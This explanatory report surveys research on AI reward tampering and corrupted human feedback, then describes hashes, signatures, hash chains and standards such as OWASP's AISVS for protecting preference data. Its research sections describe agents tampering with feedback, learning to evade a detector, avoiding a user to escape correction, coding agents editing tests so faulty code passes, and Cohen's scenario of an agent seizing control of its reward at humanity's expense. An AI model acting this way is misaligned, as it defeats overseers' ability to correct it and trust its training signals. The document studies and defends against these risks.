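In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a remedy. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks about the other, which the supervisor scores with its long-term consequences in mind. Training uses only that score. If the action carried out tampers with the feedback, the false score will usually go to a different action.

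Suppose the agent chooses between collecting an apple, which deserves a score of 1, and pushing a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, the apple gets 1 and the push gets 10, so the agent learns to push. With decoupled approval, if the agent is equally likely to take either action, half of all scores get the extra 10, regardless of which action the question was about. Scores for the apple then average 1 + 5 = 6, and scores for the push average 0 + 5 = 5. The difference of 1 matches the difference between the deserved scores, so the agent learns to collect apples.

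The general proof works the same way. If δ(s, k) is the deserved score for action k in state s, and tampering adds an amount c, the average training update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)]

where π(k|s) is the probability that the agent picks k, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Because c doesn't depend on k, it multiplies the average of ∇log π(k|s), which is always zero. Tampering adds noise to training but doesn't push it in any direction.

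In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the real one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
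| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone produced most of the improvement. Because the supervisor's score already covers long-term consequences, the agent needs to consider only its next step and has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, though it still moved them when it came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering and brought the rate down to that of an agent with a secure reward, which presumably disturbed the blocks only by accident. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

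The detector stopped 98% of episodes when the researchers tried it on a tampering agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned behaviour that the detector missed, and tampered without interruption in 46% of episodes. Success at detecting past tampering is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an agent that is still learning.

The supervisor in these tests was a neural network trained on the true scores, so it didn't get tired or make the kinds of mistakes people make. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts all scores equally, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of many realistic kinds of tampering. An agent that could raise only the scores for questions about tampering would defeat the method.

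### Agents that protect a faulty reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse another remedy, in which the agent plans by evaluating every possible future with its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards, because it evaluates the result with the current function.

An agent that protects its reward function may also resist correction. In one small grid world, the designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. A laboratory would usually want the second agent, though the first better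 protects its reward function against accidents.

### The camera and the sheet of paper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its own reward even if its designers rewarded exactly the right things. Its main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

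Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, as the designers intend, or the number that the camera sees. Cohen sets out six premises in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
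3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Experiments that would settle the question are cheap.
5. With enough possible actions, some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the first premise with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points. He thinks much economically valuable work is similar.

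Given the second and fourth premises, the agent could run an experiment by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper, which rules out the box as the source of its reward. No experiment could rule out the camera, because everything the agent learns about the box reaches it through the camera.

The experiment is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step, must give up one step's reward to run a test, and has a 50% chance of getting a result that lets it earn 1 per step from then on. With five steps left, it would give up 0.7 for an average gain of 4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6, so the test isn't worth running. With 1,000 steps left, the average gain is about 150. Cohen accepts that an agent with a short enough planning horizon should not behave as he predicts.

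The third premise depends most on the setting. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a program that checks the result. Cohen expects such an agent to assume the simple explanation. An agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers would need little extra complexity to consider the more complex explanation.

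The last two premises are why an odd experiment would end in catastrophe. Once the agent optimizes only for what the camera records, it can always use more energy to protect the camera. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera, and conclude that no energy would be left for people to survive on.

If the first four premises hold but the fifth does not, the agent would have a motive for large-scale tampering but no means. Cohen doubts that it would tamper on a small scale instead, because people would notice and switch it off, which would reduce its long-term reward. The REALab agents did tamper on a small scale, but they faced no risk of being switched off for it. Cohen's paper discusses several ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons and learning by imitation, and raises concerns about each. Cohen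 has also designed an agent that violates the second premise.

### Whether a model wants its reward

The interviewers put a well-known objection to Cohen, which they credited to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, a reward determines how an algorithm adjusts a model's weights, without the model needing to know that the reward exists, let alone want it. One interviewer compared this to breeding dogs from the best performer in each litter. After many generations the dogs are very good at the task, but none has learned that anyone was selecting them.

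If that is right, the first premise may be false. A chatbot that people rate for good summaries may learn habits that produce them without ever forming a hypothesis about where its ratings come from.

Cohen answers first by suggesting that the word "reward" be dropped. An agent that has to work out new tasks needs some observations that it treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on a screen, and it can interfere with those observations whether or not they are called reward. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He concedes that a narrow system might simply want to win at chess, but says this is the same as an overwhelming bias towards the intended explanation. Designers would have to create that bias and check that it was there.

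The first part is convincing for agents that read a score while they work. It applies less well to a chatbot trained with RLHF, which usually writes its response without seeing any rating and has its weights updated afterwards. The second part is more an intuition than an argument, because evolution and training both produce skilful behaviour in organisms and models that don't represent what selected them.

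However, the objection applies only to planned tampering. The REALab agents didn't need a concept of reward to move the blocks. Moving them had led to high scores, so training made it more common. A model could learn to tamper in the same way if it happened to do so often enough during training.

### Preference data that the model shapes

A model can also steer its own training without altering a record or detecting that it is in training. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, ICML 2026) studies a model whose better answers share an unwanted feature. Raters choose those answers for their quality, but a preference pair doesn't record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learns to reward the feature too.

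The researchers built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. They collected four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst.

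In 41% of the pairs GPT-4.1 labeled, only the preferred response contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the rejected response did. When people labeled responses, the figures were similar, at 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the keyword itself, since it preferred the version without it 79% of the time when two responses were otherwise similar.

A reward model trained on these pairs scored the keyword version higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100%, and DPO produced the same result. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, without further training the language model, raised the share from 20% to 60%. This selection method also amplified nine more worrying features, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and Tesla, and statements in favour of the model's own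 preservation.

The unwanted feature became more common only when it was linked to quality. When the answers with the keyword were slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, but when they were no better, the share didn't rise. The trigger phrase was unnecessary, since the share rose from 45% to 97% in a model that mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts.

The biased feedback could also affect other models, though less strongly. After two models without the built-in link trained with reward models that had learned from the same pairs, their use of the keyword rose from 10% to 21% in one case and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test of the reward model, an ordinary dataset with 5% biased pairs was enough to reproduce the effect.

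Hahm and colleagues tried several defences:

| Defence | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Result for quality |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | Beat the starting model more than 90% of the time |
| RRM, which tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features | 67% | Beat it 70% of the time |
| InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant features | 59% | Beat it 64% of the time |

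The defences that limited the keyword also limited the improvement in quality. When new preferences were collected and the reward model retrained, the keyword spread much more slowly by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly. Reward models from elsewhere that penalised the keyword didn't help either, because the answers containing it really were better. The researchers also tried to detect the problem by looking for two distinct clusters of answers to the same prompt, one with higher rewards. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and two for an ordinary one, but its false positive rate for identifying affected prompts was 56%.

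In this taxonomy, the case is closest to a preference question that omits something the laboratory cares about. Despite the paper's title, it isn't channel corruption in the narrow sense. Each record comes from the right rater and matches what that rater chose, so signatures and access controls wouldn't detect a problem. It isn't quite reward tampering either, which Hahm and colleagues treat as distinct because their model does nothing to maximise its reward. If an attacker had deliberately created the link between quality and a brand name, that would be data poisoning, but it would have happened before the first rater saw a response.

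A laboratory might do better by changing what it asks raters, for instance by having them score brand promotion separately from helpfulness. But someone would have to suspect brand promotion in advance, and a rater may not notice that one product keeps appearing across thousands of prompts that other people are judging.

### Test code and human judgements

The experiments described so far involve simulated supervisors or a model that researchers altered on purpose. An earlier experiment, from 2024, came closer to direct tampering by a language model. Anthropic researchers showed that models could alter files that defined their reward function. Hahm and colleagues point out that training didn't use those files, so the edits couldn't affect what the models learned.

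Editing reward code is different from interfering with human feedback. A coding agent can often access the automated tests that grade its work, and if it changes a test so that faulty code passes, it has tampered with its reward. But it hasn't corrupted human feedback, because no person judged the code. The obvious protection is to keep the tests where the agent can't write to them. An agent that has learned to edit tests might also edit a file of human preference pairs if it could reach one, but editing tests doesn't prove that it would.

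Some evidence that models influence people's feedback comes from outside constructed tests. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions in ways that produce more "likes", which they would count as tampering if it is true. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is better documented, but OpenAI attributed it to the balance of its reward signals, not to deliberate manipulation by the model.

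Neither the DeepMind studies nor *Alignment Tampering* reports a model changing a real person's stored judgement. This is limited reassurance, because none of these studies looked for such changes in a working laboratory. Hahm and colleagues call it an open question whether even their indirect effect arises in ordinary training.

The likelihood of direct interference depends largely on what the model can access. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent has few chances to tamper if all its training data existed before it acted. They expect real projects to alternate between collecting data and training, which gives the agent new chances to tamper. They also expect accidental tampering to be more common when the feedback system uses the same things that the agent handles in its task. A chatbot that only writes replies has no direct access to the database of votes, but an agent that maintains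 its developer's data software could come across those records in its normal work.

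## Integrity checks and provenance records

A vendor can detect a changed vote by comparing it with a separate copy of the original clicks. A cryptographic hash can replace the full copy and is much shorter. The vendor can also check whose system approved a record by verifying its digital signature.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The widely used SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, or about 10⁷⁷, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two files with the same hash.

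A laboratory that saves a dataset's hash can recalculate it months later and compare the two. If they match, nobody has changed the file since. If they differ, the hash doesn't show which vote changed or what it used to be, so the laboratory also needs a backup. Hashing each record separately at least shows which records changed.

A hash gives little protection if it sits in the same folder as the file. Anyone who can edit the file can run the same public procedure on the new version and replace the old hash. Digital signatures address this by using two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. Someone who edits the file without the private key can't make a new signature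 that passes. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends hashes for integrity and signatures for authentication.

A signature protects only the data it covers. If a server signs only the statement "rater 12 chose the left response", someone could attach that signature to a different comparison, or swap the two responses in the file, and the signature would still be valid. The signed record therefore has to include the prompt, both responses in the order the rater saw them, the choice, the rater's code and the time. A serial number also stops anyone from copying a valid vote and counting it twice. OWASP's *2. Input threats* describes a similar signed receipt for AI systems in use, which covers a hash of the input, the output and the processing context.

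### A chain of three votes

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal whether any are missing. If an administrator deletes 60 votes for A, every remaining signature is still valid. A hash chain fixes this by calculating each record's hash from the record and the previous hash, so each hash depends on all the earlier records.

A toy version is small enough to check by hand. Write each vote as a number made of the comparison's number followed by 1 for A or 2 for B, so that a vote for A in comparison 101 becomes 1011. Then calculate each link as

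h_i = (h_(i−1) + r_i)² mod 9973

where r_i is the vote, h_(i−1) is the previous link (0 for the first vote), and "mod 9973" means the remainder after dividing by 9973. The first link is 1011² = 1,022,121, which leaves a remainder of 4875.

| Vote | Number | Original link | Link if the first vote becomes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 101, A | 1011 | 4875 | 6898 |
| Comparison 102, B | 1022 | 8731 | 6203 |
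| Comparison 103, A | 1031 | 4629 | 2425 |

If an administrator changes the first vote to B without updating the links, the check fails at that vote, because its link should now be 6898 but the log contains 4875. Replacing 4875 with 6898 only moves the failure to the second vote, whose link should now be 6203. To hide the change, the administrator would have to recalculate every later link.

Anyone who can write to the whole log can easily recalculate the links, even millions of them, and the rewritten chain will be consistent. The change can then be detected only from the last link. If the laboratory, or anyone else outside the administrator's reach, kept the original value of 4629, it won't match the new value of 2425. The saved value also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. Removing the third vote, for example, leaves a valid chain, but it ends in 8731 instead of 4629.

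The vendor has to publish the latest hash or send it to someone else, and how often it does so matters. If a vendor collects 10,000 votes a day and sends one hash each night, an administrator can rewrite a whole day's votes before any outside evidence of them exists. Sending a hash hourly would leave only the past hour's votes exposed.

(The toy function is useless for security. It has fewer than 10,000 possible results, so an attacker could find a different record with the same link after a few thousand tries.)

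### Append-only logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Some storage systems enforce this by refusing to overwrite a file until a set date. A tamper-evident log makes overwriting detectable but doesn't prevent it, and usually relies on a hash chain and an outside copy of the latest hash. Both kinds still allow corrections. If a rater pressed the wrong button, the vendor adds an entry that overrides the original vote without deleting it.

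Checking a long chain from the start is slow, so large logs often arrange their hashes in a tree. The software hashes each vote, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. A million votes take 20 rounds. To prove that one vote is in the log, the vendor supplies about 20 other hashes, enough to recalculate the final hash. A laboratory could therefore check a sample of votes against the log without receiving every other customer's data.

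Publishing hashes carries a small risk of revealing votes. A vote has only two possible values, so anyone who knew the rest of the record could hash both versions and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

### What happens after the vote

Laboratories have good reasons to change feedback files, and any change produces a new hash. They may convert votes on an eight-point scale into plain preferences, for example, or delete a careless rater's work. A check that only compares hashes would flag every one of these changes.

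A provenance record lets an investigator distinguish legitimate changes, such as file conversion and filtering, from tampering. For each step, it lists the hashes of the input and output files, the version of the software used, and the person who approved the change. Anyone with the original data can then rerun the step and check whether the output matches. For filtering, the record must also list what was removed and why.

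Comparing a processing step's output with the stored scores would probably have caught a mistake like the one in UltraFeedback, where some scores of 1 became 10. But somebody has to rerun the step or read the results. If the vendor only hashed the finished file, the wrong scores would pass the check, because the hash only detects changes made after it was computed.

OpenAI's reversed reward sign is harder to catch with signatures. The stored votes were right and the company's own researchers changed the code, so signatures on both the votes and the code could have been valid. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* recommends version control and restricted access for RLHF datasets and reward functions, with different people writing, reviewing and deploying changes. A second person might have noticed the sign, and version control would have shown when it changed. A short test run on votes with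 an obvious right answer would have been a more reliable way to catch the error than either.

### False judgements with valid signatures

If someone buys a rater's account, logs in and votes for the worse response, the server will sign the vote, add it to the log and send the latest hash to the laboratory. Every integrity check will pass, then and later, because the record matches what the server received. The checks would also pass for a chatbot's verdict, a saboteur's deliberately false vote, or an answer that malicious software on the rater's laptop changed before it reached the server.

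A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. Signing votes on the rater's own device instead of the server would also protect them from tampering in the vendor's front-end software and on the network, and a hardware security key could in principle sign every vote. But most such keys have no screen, so a rater who touched the key would approve whatever the computer had sent to it, including a vote that malicious software had just reversed. Touching a key several hundred times a day would also become a reflex.

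Signatures also don't help against someone who can use the private key. A vendor's engineer with access to the signing service could have it sign false votes as they arrive, and the signatures would make those votes look more trustworthy. Vendors can keep the key in separate hardware that signs without revealing it, which prevents theft of the key but not misuse by anyone allowed to request signatures.

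### The OWASP standard

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a security checklist for AI systems. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

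The first chapter covers training data, and the rules on labelling changed considerably while contributors were drafting it. In March 2026 they accepted a change that brought human feedback in by name. The wording after that change had four parts:

- Labelling platforms must control access and keep audit logs, and the annotator's identity must stay with the exported dataset, so that each annotation or preference pair leads back to a specific, verified person (Level 1).
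- Hashes or digital signatures must protect annotations and feedback records, including RLHF preference pairs (Level 2).
- Labelling logs must be tamper-evident (Level 2).
- Sensitive information in labels must be redacted, anonymised or encrypted (Level 2).

The first point mattered because a vendor can keep excellent records of who did what inside its platform and still deliver a file of anonymous votes. If one rater later turns out to be a saboteur, the laboratory cannot find that person's work in its training data without going back to the vendor. The draft said explicitly that attribution should last throughout the training pipeline.

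A later, much shorter draft kept access control at Level 1, and "cryptographic integrity" for labelling artifacts and the protection of sensitive information at Level 2. Its labelling section no longer mentioned preference pairs, the annotator's identity or tamper-evident logs. A subsequent edit removed the rule that platforms record all labelling activity, along with logging rules in several other chapters. The editors may have meant to cover logging in the standard's separate chapter on monitoring and logging.

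The released version probably follows the shorter draft. Its C9.4.3 is a rule about replacing AI agents' credentials on a schedule, which got that number in the edit that removed the logging requirements. This evidence is indirect, and the labelling section could have changed again before release. But a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor who meets AISVS 1.0 keeps rater identities with preference pairs. OWASP warns that numbers can change between versions and recommends citing the version with each requirement. Copying the full wording into a contract would be safer.

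A vendor could meet a requirement for "cryptographic integrity" by storing a plain hash beside the data, where an intruder could replace the hash. The shorter draft also kept one rule aimed directly at feedback, which required integrity checks, poisoning detection and human review in pipelines that train on safety violations, such as blocked prompts and filtered answers. The rule was at Level 3, so most systems could skip it.

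### China's standard for data annotation

*GB/T 45674-2025* is a Chinese national standard specifically for generative AI data annotation. China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It sets security requirements for annotation platforms and tools, annotation rules, personnel and the checking of results, and describes how to assess each of these. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

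The detailed clauses below come from the draft that officials published for comment in April 2024, as translated in *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The final version may differ. The draft includes what it calls comparison data, which annotators produce by rating or ranking several responses for use in reinforcement learning.

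| Subject | What the 2024 draft required | Evidence in the final version's headings |
|---|---|---|
| Platform security | Regular assessments, with records of each flaw and its repair | A chapter on platform and tool security |
| Logging | Enough detail to trace how the data was processed, and records of access and changes | No separate heading |
| Access | Annotators see only their assigned tasks, and lose access when they lose their qualification | No separate heading |
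| Roles | Different people annotate, review, settle disputes and supervise | Sections on task assignment and personnel management |
| Review | Sampling of results, and at least one reviewer for every safety-related item | A section on verifying safety annotation |
| Workplaces | Restricted annotation areas, or secure devices and connections for remote workers | No separate heading |

The draft's rule on corrections required something close to a full provenance record. For each correction, the organisation had to keep the original and new answers, who gave each one and when. An investigator could use this to see who had changed a vote and what it had been. However, none of the draft's logging clauses required hashes, signatures or tamper-evident storage, so an administrator who could edit the database might also be able to edit the correction records.

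Barring anyone from holding two roles in the same task helps protect against a dishonest annotator. If a vendor assigns reviewers at random and one in 20 is corrupt, a corrupt annotator's work would reach a corrupt reviewer only about 5% of the time. The rule gives less protection against a dishonest arbitrator, whose decisions on disputes are final. That person could pick the worse response in every disputed case, and each decision would still be properly recorded in the file.

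Under the draft, organisations that bring annotators together in one place were to mark off the annotation area and keep unauthorised people out. Organisations with remote annotators had to secure each annotator's device and network connection, but the draft did not specify how, which leaves the laptop-farm problem unsolved.

Some of the draft's thresholds suit ordinary mistakes better than attacks. The draft required an organisation to throw out a whole batch if more than 5% of the batch's safety-related records broke the rules. Under the most favourable conditions for the attacker, Pathmanathan and colleagues' backdoor worked with only 0.5% of the data poisoned.

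CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety also included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that presents China in an unflattering light. The draft required at least 30% of the annotations for fine-tuning to be safety-related in this broad sense. Signed logs and separated roles would protect a censor's instructions as effectively as anyone else's, and a record of who approved each answer could expose an annotator who approved one the censor wanted blocked.

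### Government guidance and dataset credentials

The May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, also available as the FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), sets out protections for each stage of an AI system's life. During data collection, it calls for integrity, authenticity, access controls and secure transfer. During model building, it emphasizes protecting data from tampering, and before release, comprehensive security testing. It lists maliciously modified data as a risk during both collection and model building. The feedback channel is exposed at both stages, because an attacker who failed to compromise the vendor's database could still reach the laboratory's copy.

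The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group best known for signed labels that record a photograph's origin and edits. These labels, called Content Credentials, can also cover training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains that a dataset in a single file can have one credential containing its hash. For a dataset spread over many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an ingredient, and media files may have their own credentials. The guidance proposes the same approach for streamed data.

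The ingredient structure suits weekly deliveries from a vendor. Each batch could have its own credential, and the laboratory's combined dataset could list all the batches. If one batch turned out to be bad, engineers could find every dataset that contained it. According to C2PA's guidance, the hash can also show that a poisoning attack hasn't modified the dataset, but it detects only changes made after someone created the credential. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the hostile ratings were in the training set from the start, so the hash would have matched.

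### Who has to comply

None of these texts binds AI laboratories in general. The joint government guidance describes best practices, OWASP's standard is voluntary, and C2PA's guidance advises on using a voluntary technical standard. The "T" in the Chinese standard's name marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. A customer can still make any of them binding by writing it into a contract. OWASP suggests using its requirements to evaluate vendors.

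Certification can also put pressure on companies to verify what they download. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, requires those seeking its certificate to check hashes or signatures on downloaded models, software and datasets before use. This check wouldn't reveal votes that someone altered before the publisher calculated the hash.

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Label Studio's *Operationalizing Compliance with the EU AI Act’s High-Risk Requirements* presents the software's access controls and locked dataset snapshots, both available only in the paid edition, as ways to meet those rules. The company has a commercial interest in this reading of the law, though locked snapshots would be useful regardless.

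*Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), from the security consultancy Blueinfy, reports that the firm gives clients AISVS questionnaires before or during development, which the firm says reduces later redesign and repair. Blueinfy sells these reviews, names no clients and doesn't discuss human feedback, so its account is evidence of interest in the standard, but not that any laboratory signs its preference data. The Chinese companies on the drafting list helped write their standard, but that doesn't show they follow it. To find out whether a vendor does, a buyer has to ask for a sample log and try to verify it.

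### Matching checks to kinds of corruption

| Check | Detects | Misses | Helps trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash held by someone else | Any change to a file after hashing | False data already in the file | Roughly when the change happened |
| Signature made when the vote arrives | Later edits by anyone without the key | Votes that were false on arrival, and misuse of the key | Which system accepted the vote |
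| Hash chain with outside copies of the latest hash | Changed, reordered or deleted entries | Entries that were false or missing from the start | The period in which a change occurred |
| Provenance record | Conversions and deletions that nobody can explain or reproduce | False votes, and false entries in an unprotected record | Which person, tool or step changed the data |
| Rater's code kept with each vote | Nothing by itself | Shared and stolen accounts | All the work from one account |
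| Known votes entered through the rating page | Swapped buttons and faulty recording | Selective changes to other votes | Whether the fault lies between the page and delivery |
| Repeat votes on a trusted computer | Frequent reversals by a rater's own machine | Rare reversals, and raters who lie both times | Which machines need inspection |
| Gold questions | Guessing and careless work | Sabotage on subjects they don't cover | Which accounts need review |
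| Security audit, such as the one of Gradio | Flaws that could allow tampering | Tampering by people with legitimate access | Possible ways in |

The table omits access controls and separated roles because they prevent changes rather than detect them. It also omits robust training because that limits the effect of bad votes without finding them.

No row covers a vetted rater who votes dishonestly on one subject and carefully on everything else. The best available evidence against that rater is a second opinion on that subject from someone independent. A database administrator who flips labels after collection is the easiest culprit to catch, if the outside hashes exist before the flip. Cryptography is therefore most useful against the people with the broadest access, who could otherwise do the most damage.

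### Costs in money and privacy

The cryptography costs almost nothing. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes and a common kind of signature takes 64, so hashing and signing each of a million preference pairs adds about 96 megabytes. Most of the expense is the time staff spend managing keys, keeping old versions, updating the provenance record whenever a script changes, and investigating mismatches that usually have innocent causes. Small teams may also have to move to a paid edition of their labelling software to get logs and snapshots.

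Checking the judgements costs far more than checking the files. If a laboratory buys 100,000 comparisons at $3 each, it pays $300,000. Having three people judge every pair would add $600,000, while repeating only 5% of the comparisons, on the most sensitive subjects, would add $15,000. It makes sense to protect the records first with either approach, because an administrator who can alter the original votes may also be able to alter the repeats.

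Provenance records reduce raters' privacy. A log that ties a named person to every judgement, with exact times, shows when they worked and how fast. On political or religious prompts, it may also reveal what they believe. The March draft of OWASP's standard called for attribution to a specific, verified person, which a laboratory could read as a reason to collect names, although a stable code for each rater would be enough.

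Append-only logs are another reason to identify raters by code rather than by name. European law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in some circumstances, but removing a name from a hash chain breaks every later link. Replacing the name with its hash doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with a list of likely names can hash each one and look for a match. If the log contains only random codes, the vendor can delete the separate table that links them to people. The vendor can then still find and remove everything entered under a bad rater's code, but it may not be able to tell whether the same person has come back under a new one.
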